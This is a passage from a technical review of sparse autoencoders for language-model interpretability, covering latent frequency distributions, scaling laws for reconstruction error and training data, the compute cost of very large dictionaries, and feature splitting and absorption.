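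For other values of α, the threshold falls as 1/N^(1+α). The number of alive latents grew by a factor of 11.7 from the smallest of the three SAEs to the largest. The threshold should therefore have fallen by a factor of 11.7 under Zipf's law (α = 0), 14 at α = 0.07, 27 at α = 0.34 and 40 at α = 0.5. Since the threshold stayed close to 1/N for all three SAEs, the larger values of α look unlikely. The test probably can't distinguish α = 0 from α = 0.07.

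This reasoning assumes that each new latent represents one new feature. If some latents don't, a 1/N threshold is compatible with a larger α. At α = 0.5, only about 4.6 times as many features lie above a threshold ten times lower, so an SAE with ten times as many latents would have more than half of them left over after each feature had one. Those latents might represent combinations of features, or finer versions of features that the smaller SAE already had.

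Zipf's law also doesn't explain why the constant in the rule is close to 1. Suppose that 100 latents are active on an average token and that the frequencies of all 11.7 million alive latents follow Zipf's law, with none above 100%. The rarest latent would then fire about once in 1.7 million tokens, while the concepts at the threshold appear by name less than once in 11.7 million. Part of this sevenfold gap probably comes from the crude search for names. Frequencies may also fall faster than Zipf's law predicts among the rarest latents.

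### Measured latent frequencies

Latent frequencies are much easier to measure than feature frequencies. A researcher runs an SAE over a large sample of text, counts how often each latent fires, sorts the counts and plots them against rank on logarithmic axes. A power law appears as a straight line with slope −(1+α).

The slope between the 100th and the 10,000th latent is −0.74 for a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with about 32,000. Since the slope is −(1+α), these correspond to α = −0.26 and α = −0.43, not 0.74 and 0.57.

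A negative α cannot describe an endless tail. At α = −0.43, the sum of the first N frequencies grows roughly as N^0.43, so extending the line to a hundred times as many latents would make about seven times as many active on each token, and extending it to a million times as many would make about 380 times as many active. The curve must either become steeper than −1 at some point or end. The slopes between ranks 100 and 10,000 therefore describe the middle of the distribution, and using them in the error formula would be a mistake.

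The difference in slope between the two SAEs may not mean much either. Rank 10,000 is about 60% of the way through the smaller dictionary but 30% of the way through the larger one. If both curves bend downwards near the end, the measurement includes more of the bend for the smaller SAE and gives a steeper slope.

Peter and Søgaard found steeper curves in their own Gemma 2 2B SAEs, which had 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents. In the middle range, the slopes were between −1.00 and −1.20 (α between 0 and 0.2), and the largest SAE had a slightly shallower slope. The straight lines fitted only moderately well, explaining 87–89% of the variation in the logarithm of frequency. Beyond the middle range, the frequencies fell much faster than the power law.

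They also ranked the latents by mean squared activation, which is closer to what matters for reconstruction error because it depends on how strongly a latent fires as well as how often. The slopes were between −1.03 and −1.27, only a little steeper than for frequency alone. If rare latents fired much more weakly than common ones, the squared activations should have fallen off much faster. The assumption that all features are equally strong therefore seems a reasonable approximation, at least for latents in this range.

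In image models, the slopes can be steeper still. *Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026) treats SAE latents as words for searching images. Across seven collections of images, including birds, cars and food, the fitted slopes ranged from −1.20 to −2.32, or α between 0.20 and 1.32. The paper describes these visual words as "*more* heavy-tailed than language", but a steeper slope means a lighter tail. The counts also aren't directly comparable with those for text, because they record the number of images in which a latent fires, and a collection of bird photographs is much less varied than general text.

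All of these measurements are of latents, and they would give the frequencies of features only if each latent matched one feature. Splitting and absorption both disturb that match, as do continuous features that take up many latents.

### Is the steep end real?

The curve has to steepen somewhat if it starts as shallow as it does in the Gemma Scope SAEs. But the sharp drop in Peter and Søgaard's curves could come from how they counted and trained, even if the features themselves have no such drop.

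They measured frequencies on 100,000 tokens. A latent that fires on average once in 33,000 tokens would fire about three times in a sample of that size. If 1,000 latents all had this frequency and fired independently on each token, about 50 would never fire and about 84 would fire six times or more. Sorted from highest to lowest, their counts would slope downwards even though their true frequencies were identical. The sampling error is larger in real text because related tokens come in clusters. A sample of 100,000 tokens is about 200 passages of 512 tokens, the maximum length in training. A latent for cricket might fire hundreds of times if one of those passages is a match report, and otherwise not at all.

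Peter and Søgaard also trained their SAEs on only 50 million tokens, and they note that the Gemma Scope SAEs had at least ten times as many. Templeton and colleagues' illustration allowed 1,000 examples for each concept. By that standard, only features present on more than one token in 50,000 would have had enough. A TopK SAE mostly adjusts a latent on tokens where that latent is among the k most active, so a latent that is seldom among them learns slowly and may continue to fire too rarely. In the extreme case, the latent is dead and stops firing. Peter and Søgaard did use the extra loss term that Gao and colleagues use to revive dead latents, but a latent can keep firing and still be poorly trained.

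A longer count and a longer training run would separate these explanations. If the drop moved to rarer latents when the researchers counted across 100 million tokens, the small sample would be largely responsible for it. If it moved when they trained the same SAE for ten times as long, undertraining would be the more likely cause. Artificial data would also help, since *SynthSAEBench* lets researchers set the true feature frequencies and compare them with those of the latents. *SynthSAEBench* reports that very rare features are hard for SAEs to learn, so latent frequencies could drop steeply at the rare end even if the true feature frequencies don't. Until someone runs such tests, the middle range of Peter and Søgaard's curves is better evidence about α than the end.

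### Heaps' law and unseen features

Counting over more text creates another problem, because it also turns up new items. By Heaps' law, the number of different words in a text grows as a power of its length, with an exponent below 1. The last thousand words of a novel introduce fewer new words than the first thousand, but new ones keep appearing.

Heaps' law follows from a power law in frequency. In T tokens, feature i appears T p_i times on average, so a reader will probably have met the features for which T p_i is at least 1. Setting T p_i equal to 1 and solving for i gives

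features seen ∝ T^(1/(1+α))

In ten times as much text, 4.6 times as many features appear at α = 0.5 and 8.6 times as many at α = 0.07. Under Zipf's law, the number of features that appear is almost proportional to the length of the text.

The same formula determines how much data an SAE needs. Michaud and colleagues assume that a network needs at least τ examples of a quantum to learn it. With D training examples, it learns a number of quanta proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(1+α)). They credit an earlier model by Marcus Hutter in which one example is enough, so the network learns exactly the features that appear in its training data. If this is applied to SAEs with α = 0.5, reducing error tenfold requires 100 times as many latents and 1,000 times as many tokens. Templeton and colleagues assume that training data must grow in proportion to dictionary size, which is the special case α = 0.

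It would be useful to reverse this reasoning and estimate the total number of features from a sample. Ecologists face the same task when they estimate the number of species in a forest from the animals they have caught, and statisticians call it the unseen-species problem. The proportion of sightings that belong to species seen only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next sighting will be a new species. This estimates the share of the forest's animals that belong to unseen species, but not the number of those species.

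Suppose a researcher observes one feature on each of 10 million tokens, and 100,000 features appear only once. About 1% of the next observations should then be of new features. If the 100,000 rare observations came from a pool of 1 million equally rare features, about 5,000 pairs of them should have matched, so the researcher could rule that pool out. The expected number of matching pairs is only 0.5 for a pool of 10 billion, and zero for an endless supply. A sample without any matches is quite likely in both cases, so the researcher could not tell from it which one was true. With a sample a hundred times larger, the researcher could rule out a pool of 10 billion, but still not much larger pools.

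Extending a power law fitted to the common features doesn't solve the problem, because the data cannot confirm that the law holds where there are no observations. *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling* makes the related point that the underlying frequencies must be inferred from counts because they are never measured directly.

A further obstacle is that an SAE can't flag a feature as new the way an ecologist can recognize an unknown beetle. Its set of latents is fixed, so when a token contains a feature that has no latent, the feature ends up partly in the reconstruction error and partly in the activity of other latents. A plot of the number of different latents that have fired against the amount of text must therefore flatten as it approaches N, the total number of latents, however many features the model has.

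The language model's training may limit how far the tail extends, because a model can't learn a feature from text it has never seen. Suppose a model trained on 10 trillion tokens needs 1,000 examples to learn a feature. It would then lack features rarer than one token in 10 billion. With the two example distributions above, this leaves about 230 million features at α = 0.5 and 16 billion at α = 0.07. The first figure is about 20 times the number of alive latents in the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, and the second is more than 1,000 times as large as that number. Both figures depend heavily on the assumed 1,000 examples. If ten were enough, the cutoff would move to one token in a trillion, and the figures would rise to about 5 billion and 1.1 trillion.

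## Scaling laws for error, data and compute

Researchers can also look for a limit by training dictionaries of several sizes on the same activations and plotting error against size. A formula fitted to this plot is called a scaling law. It predicts the error of dictionaries not yet trained, and similar formulas predict how much data and computation those dictionaries would need.

### Two ways to compare dictionaries

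An SAE's error depends on its size and on how long it trains. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of latents times the number of tokens, so the same compute can train a large dictionary briefly or a small one for longer.

One approach is to find the lowest loss achievable with each compute budget. Anthropic described it in the April 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, using a four-layer language model and a loss that combined squared error with the sparsity penalty. Templeton and colleagues then applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet. The lowest loss fell approximately as a power of compute, and the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. They used this trend to decide how long to train their SAE with 34 million latents.

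Gao and colleagues also found a power law in compute, although their smallest SAEs did not fit it. They call the approach "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs, because people train an SAE for its latents, and a low reconstruction error is only a means to getting them. A language model's loss is a better target because it measures the quality of the model's predictions, which are what people train it for.

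Comparing errors across dictionary sizes also favours large dictionaries, because the choice of active latents conveys information. Choosing 32 active latents can convey about 426 bits about an activation when the dictionary has 131,072 latents, and about 650 bits when it has 16.8 million. The larger SAE can therefore reach a lower error more easily, even if its latents are no better.

Dictionaries with nearly the same loss can differ substantially in how many latents are active. In some cases, Anthropic's researchers halved the number of latents and trained for twice as long, which took about the same compute. The squared error and the penalty changed by less than 1%, but the average number of active latents fell by 30%.

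The other approach is to train every SAE until its error has almost stopped falling, however much compute that takes. This shows the best reconstruction that the training method can achieve with N latents. Gao and colleagues found that the best learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, was about four times smaller for this approach than for reaching the lowest loss with a fixed amount of compute. In practice, they would prefer to train for longer than the fixed-compute approach but stop before the error levels off.

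### A law for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs to convergence on activations from five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, using passages of 64 tokens. They fitted one formula to the normalized error for different values of N and k:

error = e^(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln N − 0.042 ln k ln N) + e^(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second, the error floor, depends only on k. For k = 32, ln k is 3.466, so the power of N in the first term is −0.017 − 0.042 × 3.466 = −0.163. The formula becomes

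error = 1.49 N^(−0.163) + 0.199

An SAE with 16.8 million latents would have a total error of 0.299, with 0.100 from the first term and 0.199 from the floor. Each doubling of the dictionary removes about 11% of the first term, so halving that term takes 71 times as many latents. With 1.2 billion latents, the total error would still be 0.249.

| Active latents (k) | Exponent in N | First term at 16.8 million latents | Floor | Growth needed to halve the first term |
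|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.133 | 0.135 | 0.211 | 180 times |
| 32 | 0.163 | 0.100 | 0.199 | 71 times |
| 64 | 0.192 | 0.074 | 0.188 | 37 times |
| 128 | 0.221 | 0.054 | 0.177 | 23 times |

Larger dictionaries help more when more latents can be active. Raising k, the number of active latents, also reduces the error much more efficiently than raising N, the dictionary size. At 16.8 million latents, raising k from 32 to 128 lowers the total error from 0.299 to 0.231, a larger reduction than multiplying N by 71 would bring. However, a reader then has four times as many latents to interpret on each token.

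The formula applies only when k is small compared with the number of dimensions, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that number. In GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, the trends bent noticeably by k = 512. At values of k this large, some SAEs used many latents that fired on a large share of tokens, and these were harder to interpret.

The figures for 16.8 million latents are also predictions from the formula. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE of that size on 40 billion tokens, but they lacked the resources to train it to convergence and left it out of the series.

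### How good is the evidence for a floor?

Gao and colleagues did not expect an error floor at first, since an SAE of unlimited size can reconstruct any activation perfectly. They added one because it substantially improved the fit. They suspect that activations contain components with varying amounts of structure, some of which may be close to random noise.

To see how SAEs handle pure noise, they trained some on random 768-dimensional data with k = 32. The error fell only as N^(−0.04), compared with about N^(−0.26) for GPT-2 small. This suggests an alternative to the floor: part of the error could keep falling, but so slowly that it looks constant. For example, let M be N divided by 16.8 million, and consider the formula

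error = 0.28 M^(−0.04) + 0.019 M^(−0.29)

This formula has no floor, so its error eventually falls to zero. Yet between 131,000 and 16.8 million latents, it stays within half a percent of the law for k = 32. At a billion latents, the formula gives an error of 0.244 and the law gives 0.250. Even at a trillion, they give 0.181 and 0.216.

The fit is therefore good evidence that a single power law is wrong and that larger dictionaries bring diminishing returns over the sizes tested. It doesn't show that the error would stop falling near 0.2, because a continued slow decline would look almost the same over that range. Researchers would need either a much wider range of sizes or independent evidence about what the remaining error contains to tell the two apart.

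The choice also affects the exponent. A single power law through the GPT-4 formula's values at 131,000 and 16.8 million latents would have an exponent of about 0.07 instead of 0.163.

### Larger language models are harder to reconstruct

Gao and colleagues found that, in the GPT-4 family with k fixed at 32, larger language models needed more latents to reach the same error. In the larger models, the error also fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

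*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. With about 32,000 latents, the normalized error was 0.20 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.26 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

Results from different papers suggest that error is higher for larger models when dictionary size and sparsity are similar. With about 131,000 latents and around 32 active per token, the error was 0.16 for Anthropic's four-layer model and 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B in Koriagin and colleagues' experiments. The formula for GPT-4 gives 0.42. These figures come from different layers, texts and types of SAE, so only their order is informative.

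A larger model may have more features, but it may also use more of them at once. In that case, 32 active latents would capture a smaller share of the features in use. The experiments with fixed k don't separate these explanations. Gao and colleagues found that tokens later in a passage are harder to reconstruct, and suggest that their activations contain more features. If so, the error measured on their 64-token passages may understate the error on the much longer texts people give language models.

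### Why estimates of α disagree

In the simple model where features are either on or off, SAE error falls as N^(−α), so we should be able to estimate the tail exponent from the exponent of a scaling law. The table compares this estimate with the others.

| Measurement | Implied α |
|---|---|
| SAE error for GPT-4 at k = 32, with a floor | 0.16 |
| The same curve without a floor | 0.07 |
| SAE error for GPT-2 small | 0.26 |
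| SAE error for Llama 3.1 8B at k = 32, with a floor | 0.49 |
| The same measurements without a floor | 0.10 |
| Latent frequencies in Gemma 2 2B, middle range | 0 to 0.2 |
| Concept coverage in Claude 3 Sonnet | close to 0 |
| Language model loss, Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 |
| Language model loss, Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 |

The two values for Llama 3.1 8B come from Koriagin and colleagues' data and show how much the result depends on the floor. They trained SAEs with about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 latents, whose lowest errors were 0.347, 0.319, 0.297 and 0.280. Each doubling helped less than the one before. In their formula, the gains shrink because the error approaches a floor of 0.24, and the part above the floor falls quickly, with an exponent of 0.486. But the sizes span only a factor of eight, and the largest SAE was still improving when the researchers doubled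 its training budget. If it was undertrained, the shrinking gains are partly an artefact of too little training.

In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Neill, Wu and colleagues studied text embeddings, where one vector represents a whole passage. Their data were OpenAI embeddings of abstracts from 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 computer science papers. They trained TopK SAEs with roughly 3,000 to 14,000 latents and k between 16 and 128. The error fell as a power law with exponents of 0.12 to 0.18.

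These values are similar to those for GPT-4, but the similarity could be a coincidence. The formula has no error floor, and a less than fivefold range of sizes would be unlikely to reveal one.

A bigger problem with using any of these exponents as α is that they depend on k, while feature frequencies don't. The exponent for GPT-4 rises from 0.13 at k = 16 to 0.22 at k = 128, and O'Neill and colleagues also saw the exponent rise with k. If a token has 100 features and the SAE may use only 32 latents, a larger dictionary can lower the error by adding latents for combinations of features, without reaching any rarer features. The error curve then reflects both the feature frequencies and the limit on active latents.

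Latent frequencies only partly avoid that problem, because they also depend on how the SAE was trained. They also may not follow a power law. Gao and colleagues found that the logarithms of their latents' frequencies roughly followed a bell curve. Under a power law, the number of latents at each frequency would keep rising towards the rare end instead of peaking and then falling, so no single exponent describes their distribution. The training method may have shaped the rare end, since their extra loss term acts on latents that haven't fired for 10 million tokens.

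The exponents from language models rest on the assumption that every feature takes up the same number of parameters, and they measure improvement in predictions, not in the reconstruction of activations. A feature can matter a lot for predicting the next token but contribute little to the length of an activation, or the reverse, so there is no reason for prediction loss and reconstruction loss to fall at the same rate.

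The frequency and coverage measurements give the most direct evidence of how many rare features remain. Both support an α below about 0.2, which means a long tail. The error curves are more useful for predicting reconstruction quality at a given dictionary size and k, which they measure directly.

### How much data a dictionary needs

Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as N^0.6 for GPT-2 small and N^0.65 for GPT-4, where N is the dictionary size. A dictionary ten times larger therefore needs about 4 to 4.5 times as many tokens.

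Gao and colleagues expect this trend to break at some point, because a latent learns mainly from tokens on which it fires. If k of the N latents fire on each token, the average latent fires on kT/N of the T training tokens. If T grows as N^0.65 and k stays fixed, a dictionary a million times larger gets about 8,000 times as many tokens, but its average latent fires on only about 1/126 as many as before, so latents would eventually have almost nothing to learn from.

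These measurements seem to conflict with Templeton and colleagues' argument that data must grow in proportion to N, or faster if α is well above zero, because convergence here depends only on the average error. The rarest latents have little influence on that average, so an SAE can appear to have converged while many of them are still poorly trained. N^0.65 is probably too optimistic for someone who wants to cover rare concepts.

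An SAE can also reach a low error long before it develops useful latents. Gao and colleagues tested how well the best single latent could predict the labels in 61 tasks, such as identifying a text's language or a person's occupation. In the SAE with 16.8 million latents, good predictors began to develop only after about 10 billion training tokens.

### Fresh activations or repeated ones

Koriagin and colleagues asked how many of the training activations need to be distinct. Researchers often store activations so that they can train several SAEs on them. One activation from Llama 3.1 8B takes 8 kilobytes, so 1.28 billion fill about 10 terabytes. If an SAE could learn as well from a smaller set used repeatedly, most of that storage would be unnecessary.

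The experiment covered 96 SAEs trained on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using web text and an average of 32 active latents. It combined the four dictionary sizes with three training budgets (128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion tokens) and eight different numbers of unique activations. Repetition ranged from none, with every activation new, to 128 passes over the same small set.

SAEs did worse when they trained on small sets of unique activations. At the smallest budget, an SAE with 16,000 latents explained 58% of the variance when it trained on 1 million unique activations and 64% when all 128 million were unique. But adding new activations soon stopped helping. The table shows the smallest set that gave a result within half a percentage point of the best result at the largest budget.

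| Latents | Unique activations needed | Times repeated | Best explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20 million | 64 | 65.3% |
| 32,000 | 40 million | 32 | 68.1% |
| 64,000 | 80 million | 16 | 70.3% |
| 128,000 | 160 million | 8 | 72.0% |

The number of unique activations needed doubles when the dictionary size doubles, at about 1,200 per latent. This only loosely supports the view that data must grow in proportion to N, because the researchers tested sets that differed by factors of two. The true threshold could be anywhere between 10 and 20 million for the smallest dictionary, and between 80 and 160 million for the largest, so an exponent from 0.67 to 1.33 would fit. The lower end is barely above the 0.65 that Gao and colleagues measured for total tokens.

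To describe the diminishing value of repetition, Koriagin and colleagues convert each run into an effective number of activations:

effective number = U (1 + R* (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

Here U is the number of unique activations, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* sets how quickly repeats lose value. A repeated activation is nearly as good as a new one while R is much smaller than R*, but further repeats add almost nothing once R is much larger. The fitted R* is 103.3 D^(−0.526), where D is the dictionary size. The published coefficients match the measurements if D is in thousands of latents, which gives an R* of about 24 for the smallest dictionary and 8 for the largest. Training on 20 million activations 64 times is then equivalent to training once on about 470 million unique activations for the smallest dictionary, but only about 180 million for the largest.

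Their full law for explained variance is

explained variance = 0.760 − 0.328 D^(−0.486) − 0.440 E^(−0.477)

where E is the effective number of activations, in millions. The first subtraction is the cost of a limited dictionary and the second is the cost of limited data. Its typical error on the 96 runs was about half a percentage point. When the researchers fitted it only to the smallest and largest budgets, it predicted the middle one well. When they fitted it to the three smaller dictionaries, it predicted the largest one successfully at the largest budget, but less accurately at smaller budgets, where that dictionary was undertrained.

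The levelling off also appeared in an early and a late layer of Llama, in three Qwen3 models and with two other types of SAE. It occurred with mathematical text, where SAEs with 32,000 latents needed 80 million unique activations, and with Python code, where they needed 40 million. Koriagin and colleagues ran each combination in the main experiment only once, so they cannot say how much the results vary by chance.

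These results are a good guide to how many activations to store when reconstruction is the main concern. They are a less reliable guide for rare features, because repeating stored activations cannot supply a feature that is missing from them. If tokens were independent, a feature with frequency p would be absent from a set of U activations with probability (1 − p)^U. A feature that occurs once in a billion tokens would have an 85% chance of being absent from a set of 160 million, and its absence would barely change the explained variance.

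Automated interpretability scores, which measure how well a written explanation predicts when a latent fires, also required more unique activations than the error did. At the middle budget, the scores came close to their best values at 40, 160 and 160 million unique activations for the three smaller dictionaries, compared with 20, 40 and 80 million for explained variance. The scores improved only modestly beyond the smaller sets.

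### What a billion latents would cost

Each latent in an SAE needs one row of the encoder and one column of the decoder. For activations with 8,192 dimensions, a dictionary with a billion latents therefore has 2 × 8,192 × 10⁹, or about 1.6 × 10¹³, parameters. That is 160 times as many as a language model with 100 billion parameters has. At two bytes each, they fill 33 terabytes. Training takes several times more memory, because Adam, the standard training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every parameter. Gao and colleagues, who used Adam, already had to split their SAE with 16.8 million latents into 512 parts.

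The training data would be even larger. At 1,200 unique activations per latent, a billion latents would need 1.2 trillion activations, which would take up about 20 petabytes. Researchers could avoid storing them by running the language model during training, but they would have to run it again for every new SAE.

Most of the computation goes into the encoder, which must score every latent to find the few that should be active. The decoder only has to process those few. Gao and colleagues wrote software that exploits this, so that only the encoder's initial scoring involves every latent. For a billion latents, that step takes about 1.6 × 10¹³ operations per token, or 1.6 × 10²⁵ for a trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would take 6 × 10²⁴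 operations. Training the SAE for a single layer would take more than twice as many operations as training the model itself, and training SAEs for 80 layers would take about 200 times as many.

This agrees with Templeton and colleagues' assessment. They had no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet contains, but thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding them all. They wrote that finding the features in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had.

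The computation needed for training grows faster than the dictionary, since larger dictionaries need more tokens. A dictionary with a billion latents is about 60 times larger than one with 16.8 million. If the number of tokens grows as N^0.65, where N is the number of latents, training the larger dictionary takes about 850 times as much computation. If tokens grow in proportion to N, it takes about 3,600 times as much.

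Dead latents increase the dictionary size needed. At the rate in the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary would need 2.9 billion latents to have a billion alive. At the 7% death rate that Gao and colleagues achieved, it would need 1.1 billion. The extra loss term that helps keep latents alive adds only about 10% to the computation. The resulting reduction is large, but it happens only once and doesn't change how compute grows with N.

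Both teams suggest using a mixture of experts for large dictionaries. A small network would send each activation to one or a few of many separate dictionaries, and the SAE would score only the latents in those. This would greatly reduce the computation per token, but all the parameters would still have to be stored, and training each rare latent would still require examples of its feature.

Templeton and colleagues also hope to learn rare features from less data by using gradients, which show how the language model's later layers would respond to a change in an activation. Anthropic's April 2024 notes propose one such method, which favours latents that have few effects on the model's output, as well as keeping few latents active. In a brief trial on a one-layer model, its latents looked about as good as ordinary ones at first glance. The researchers did not report whether the method needed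 fewer examples.

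## Feature splitting, absorption and whether latents can be counted

Using a billion latents would be easier to justify if each one represented a different feature of the model. Some of the latents that a larger SAE adds represent features the smaller SAE lacked, but others split features it already had.

Bricken and colleagues named this division feature splitting. Their SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three for base64, and the one with 16,384 had many more. One of the three fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third responded to base64 containing ordinary text, a pattern the researchers found only after decoding the strings. The split also matched differences in the next token. The digit latent gave less support to another digit, which makes sense because the tokenizer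 would have merged two adjacent digits into one token.

Split latents usually point in similar directions, but they don't form a strict tree. Bricken and colleagues found that latents could merge as well as split from one dictionary size to the next.

Templeton and colleagues also saw feature splitting in Claude 3 Sonnet. A San Francisco latent in the SAE with 1 million latents split into two in the 4-million SAE and eleven in the 34-million one. The number of alive latents grew by similar factors, so the San Francisco latents remained roughly the same share of them. The two larger SAEs also had a group of earthquake latents with no nearby counterpart in the smallest SAE, where the closest latents seemed unrelated.

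Splitting can be hard to tell from new coverage. A latent for Alcatraz looks like a refinement if you start from the San Francisco latent, but like a newly covered concept if you start from a list of famous prisons. The completeness test would count it either way.

### Animal, dog, poodle

Splitting can happen even when the model's features stay fixed, because training for sparsity favors it. Suppose a model has exactly three features, "animal", "dog" and "poodle", with perpendicular directions a, d and p. Each has strength 1 when present. The activation is a for "cat", a + d for "beagle" and a + d + p for "poodle". Of every 100 animal tokens, 70 are like "cat", 25 like "beagle" and 5 like "poodle".

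One possible dictionary has a latent for each feature. Another has a latent for each kind of token, with directions a, (a + d)/√2 and (a + d + p)/√3. Both have three latents and reconstruct every token exactly, but they differ in sparsity:

| | Cat | Beagle | Poodle | Total for 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active latents, one latent per feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 135 |
| Active latents, one latent per kind of token | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
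| Total activity, one latent per feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 135 |
| Total activity, one latent per kind of token | 1 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 114 |

The sparsity penalty is proportional to total activity, so training favours the dictionary with one latent per kind of token. An ordinary encoder can implement this dictionary. For example, the cat latent can subtract the dog component from the animal component, which gives 1 on "cat" and 0 on "beagle" and "poodle". TopK training also favours this dictionary when k is small. With k = 1, it leaves no error on "poodle", while the dictionary with one latent per feature leaves a squared error of 2.

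In the favoured dictionary, one latent still points exactly along the animal direction. A researcher who looks at the tokens on which it fires will see only animals, but it never fires on a dog. This is called feature absorption, where more specific latents fire in place of a general one on some of the tokens it would otherwise cover. If cats, horses and all other animals also had their own latents, the general latent would never fire, and the split would be complete.

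Absorption also distorts frequencies. The three features are present on 100, 30 and 5 tokens, but the latents fire on 70, 25 and 5. The latent frequency curve is therefore flatter than the feature frequency curve, so an estimate of the tail exponent α from latent frequencies would be too low.

A simple hierarchy doesn't inflate the number of latents, however. There are three features and three kinds of token, so a fourth latent would have no use. Features that combine freely can inflate it. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough if two can be active at a time, but a larger SAE can have nine, one for each combination, and use only one at a time. Five properties with ten possible values each would make 50 features but 100,000 combinations, so a dictionary could keep growing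 for a long time without representing a new feature.

### Absorption in language models

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) first produced absorption on artificial data. The experiment used four perpendicular features, one present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each, and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer features could occur only together with the common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing on inputs containing both, and the rarer feature's latent came to point along a mixture of the two directions. The other two latents were unaffected.

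To look for absorption in language models, they chose a feature with an unambiguous right answer, the first letter of a word. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the letter from Gemma 2 2B's activations, and compared each probe with the closest latent in the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. None of the SAEs identified first letters as well as the probes did. In SAEs with few active latents, the letter latents seldom fired wrongly but missed many words, while in those with many active latents they missed fewer words but fired wrongly more often.

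One latent seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81. But it didn't fire on "short", although the model can spell that word. A latent for variants of "short" fired instead. This second latent's direction overlapped with the probe's "starts with S" direction about a fifth as much as the first latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

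The model used this contribution. Switching off the "short" latent affected the model's choice of letter far more than switching off any other latent, but the effect was no longer significant after the researchers removed the S component from the latent's direction.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and concluded that adjusting the dictionary size or sparsity would not be enough to fix it. Spelling is an unusually strict hierarchy, since "short" always starts with S. An SAE can merge two features without error less often when their relationship is looser, such as that between physicists and Germany.

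Enlarging a dictionary can create absorption where there was none. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs of several sizes on a small model of children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" because that name had its own latent, so no single latent covered all the female words.

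### New information or finer versions?

In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones to find out how much of a larger dictionary is new. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2 small. They called a latent in a larger SAE novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was at most 0.7. They called the others reconstruction latents, because they mostly reconstruct what the smaller SAE already covers.

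If a latent is really new, adding it to the smaller SAE should reduce the error. If it repeats something, the smaller SAE will count the same information twice and the error should rise. The researchers tested this by adding each latent of the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent SAE, one at a time:

| | Novel | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Latents that lowered the error | 628 | 281 |
| Latents that raised the error | 29 | 598 |
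| Total | 657 | 879 |

Adding all 657 novel latents cut the error by almost 10%. One of them fired on "make sure". Its closest match in the smaller SAE was a latent for "suggest", "note" and "report", with a similarity of only 0.35. On tokens where the "make sure" latent fired, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than usual, twice the increase in the larger SAE.

The reconstruction latents mainly improve sparsity. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, which extends these experiments, describes swapping them in after removing the similar latents from the smaller SAE. Adding novel latents raised the average number of active latents, and swapping in reconstruction latents lowered it. When Bussmann and Leask combined novel latents from several SAEs without swaps, a dictionary of 10,485 latents had about 110 active per token, compared with 44 in an ordinary SAE with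 12,288 latents.

Novel latents made up 43% of the 1,536-latent SAE, and Bussmann and Leask give about 35% as an overall figure. Both percentages are shares of the whole larger dictionary, but when a dictionary doubles in size, only half of its latents are additional. Novel latents are therefore equivalent to about 70% of the additional latents using the overall figure, and 86% in the 768-to-1,536 comparison. On these numbers, most of the growth goes to latents that the smaller SAE lacked rather than to splitting.

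However, whether a latent counts as "novel" depends on the threshold, which Bussmann and Leask concede is somewhat arbitrary. The later paper uses 0.4 instead of 0.7 for two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. A threshold of 0.7 can also classify a combination of known features as novel. A latent that combines three perpendicular features in equal parts has a similarity of only 0.58 with each of them, so it counts as novel even if the smaller SAE has a latent for each. The poodle latent would likewise count as novel compared with an SAE that had only an animal latent. The error test can catch some of these cases, since a redundant combination should usually raise the error. But it isn't decisive, because nearly a third of the reconstruction latents also lowered the error.

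### Taking latents apart

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be broken down further). The novel latents show that the smaller SAEs were incomplete. To test whether latents are atomic, the researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first SAE's latents instead of the model's activations.

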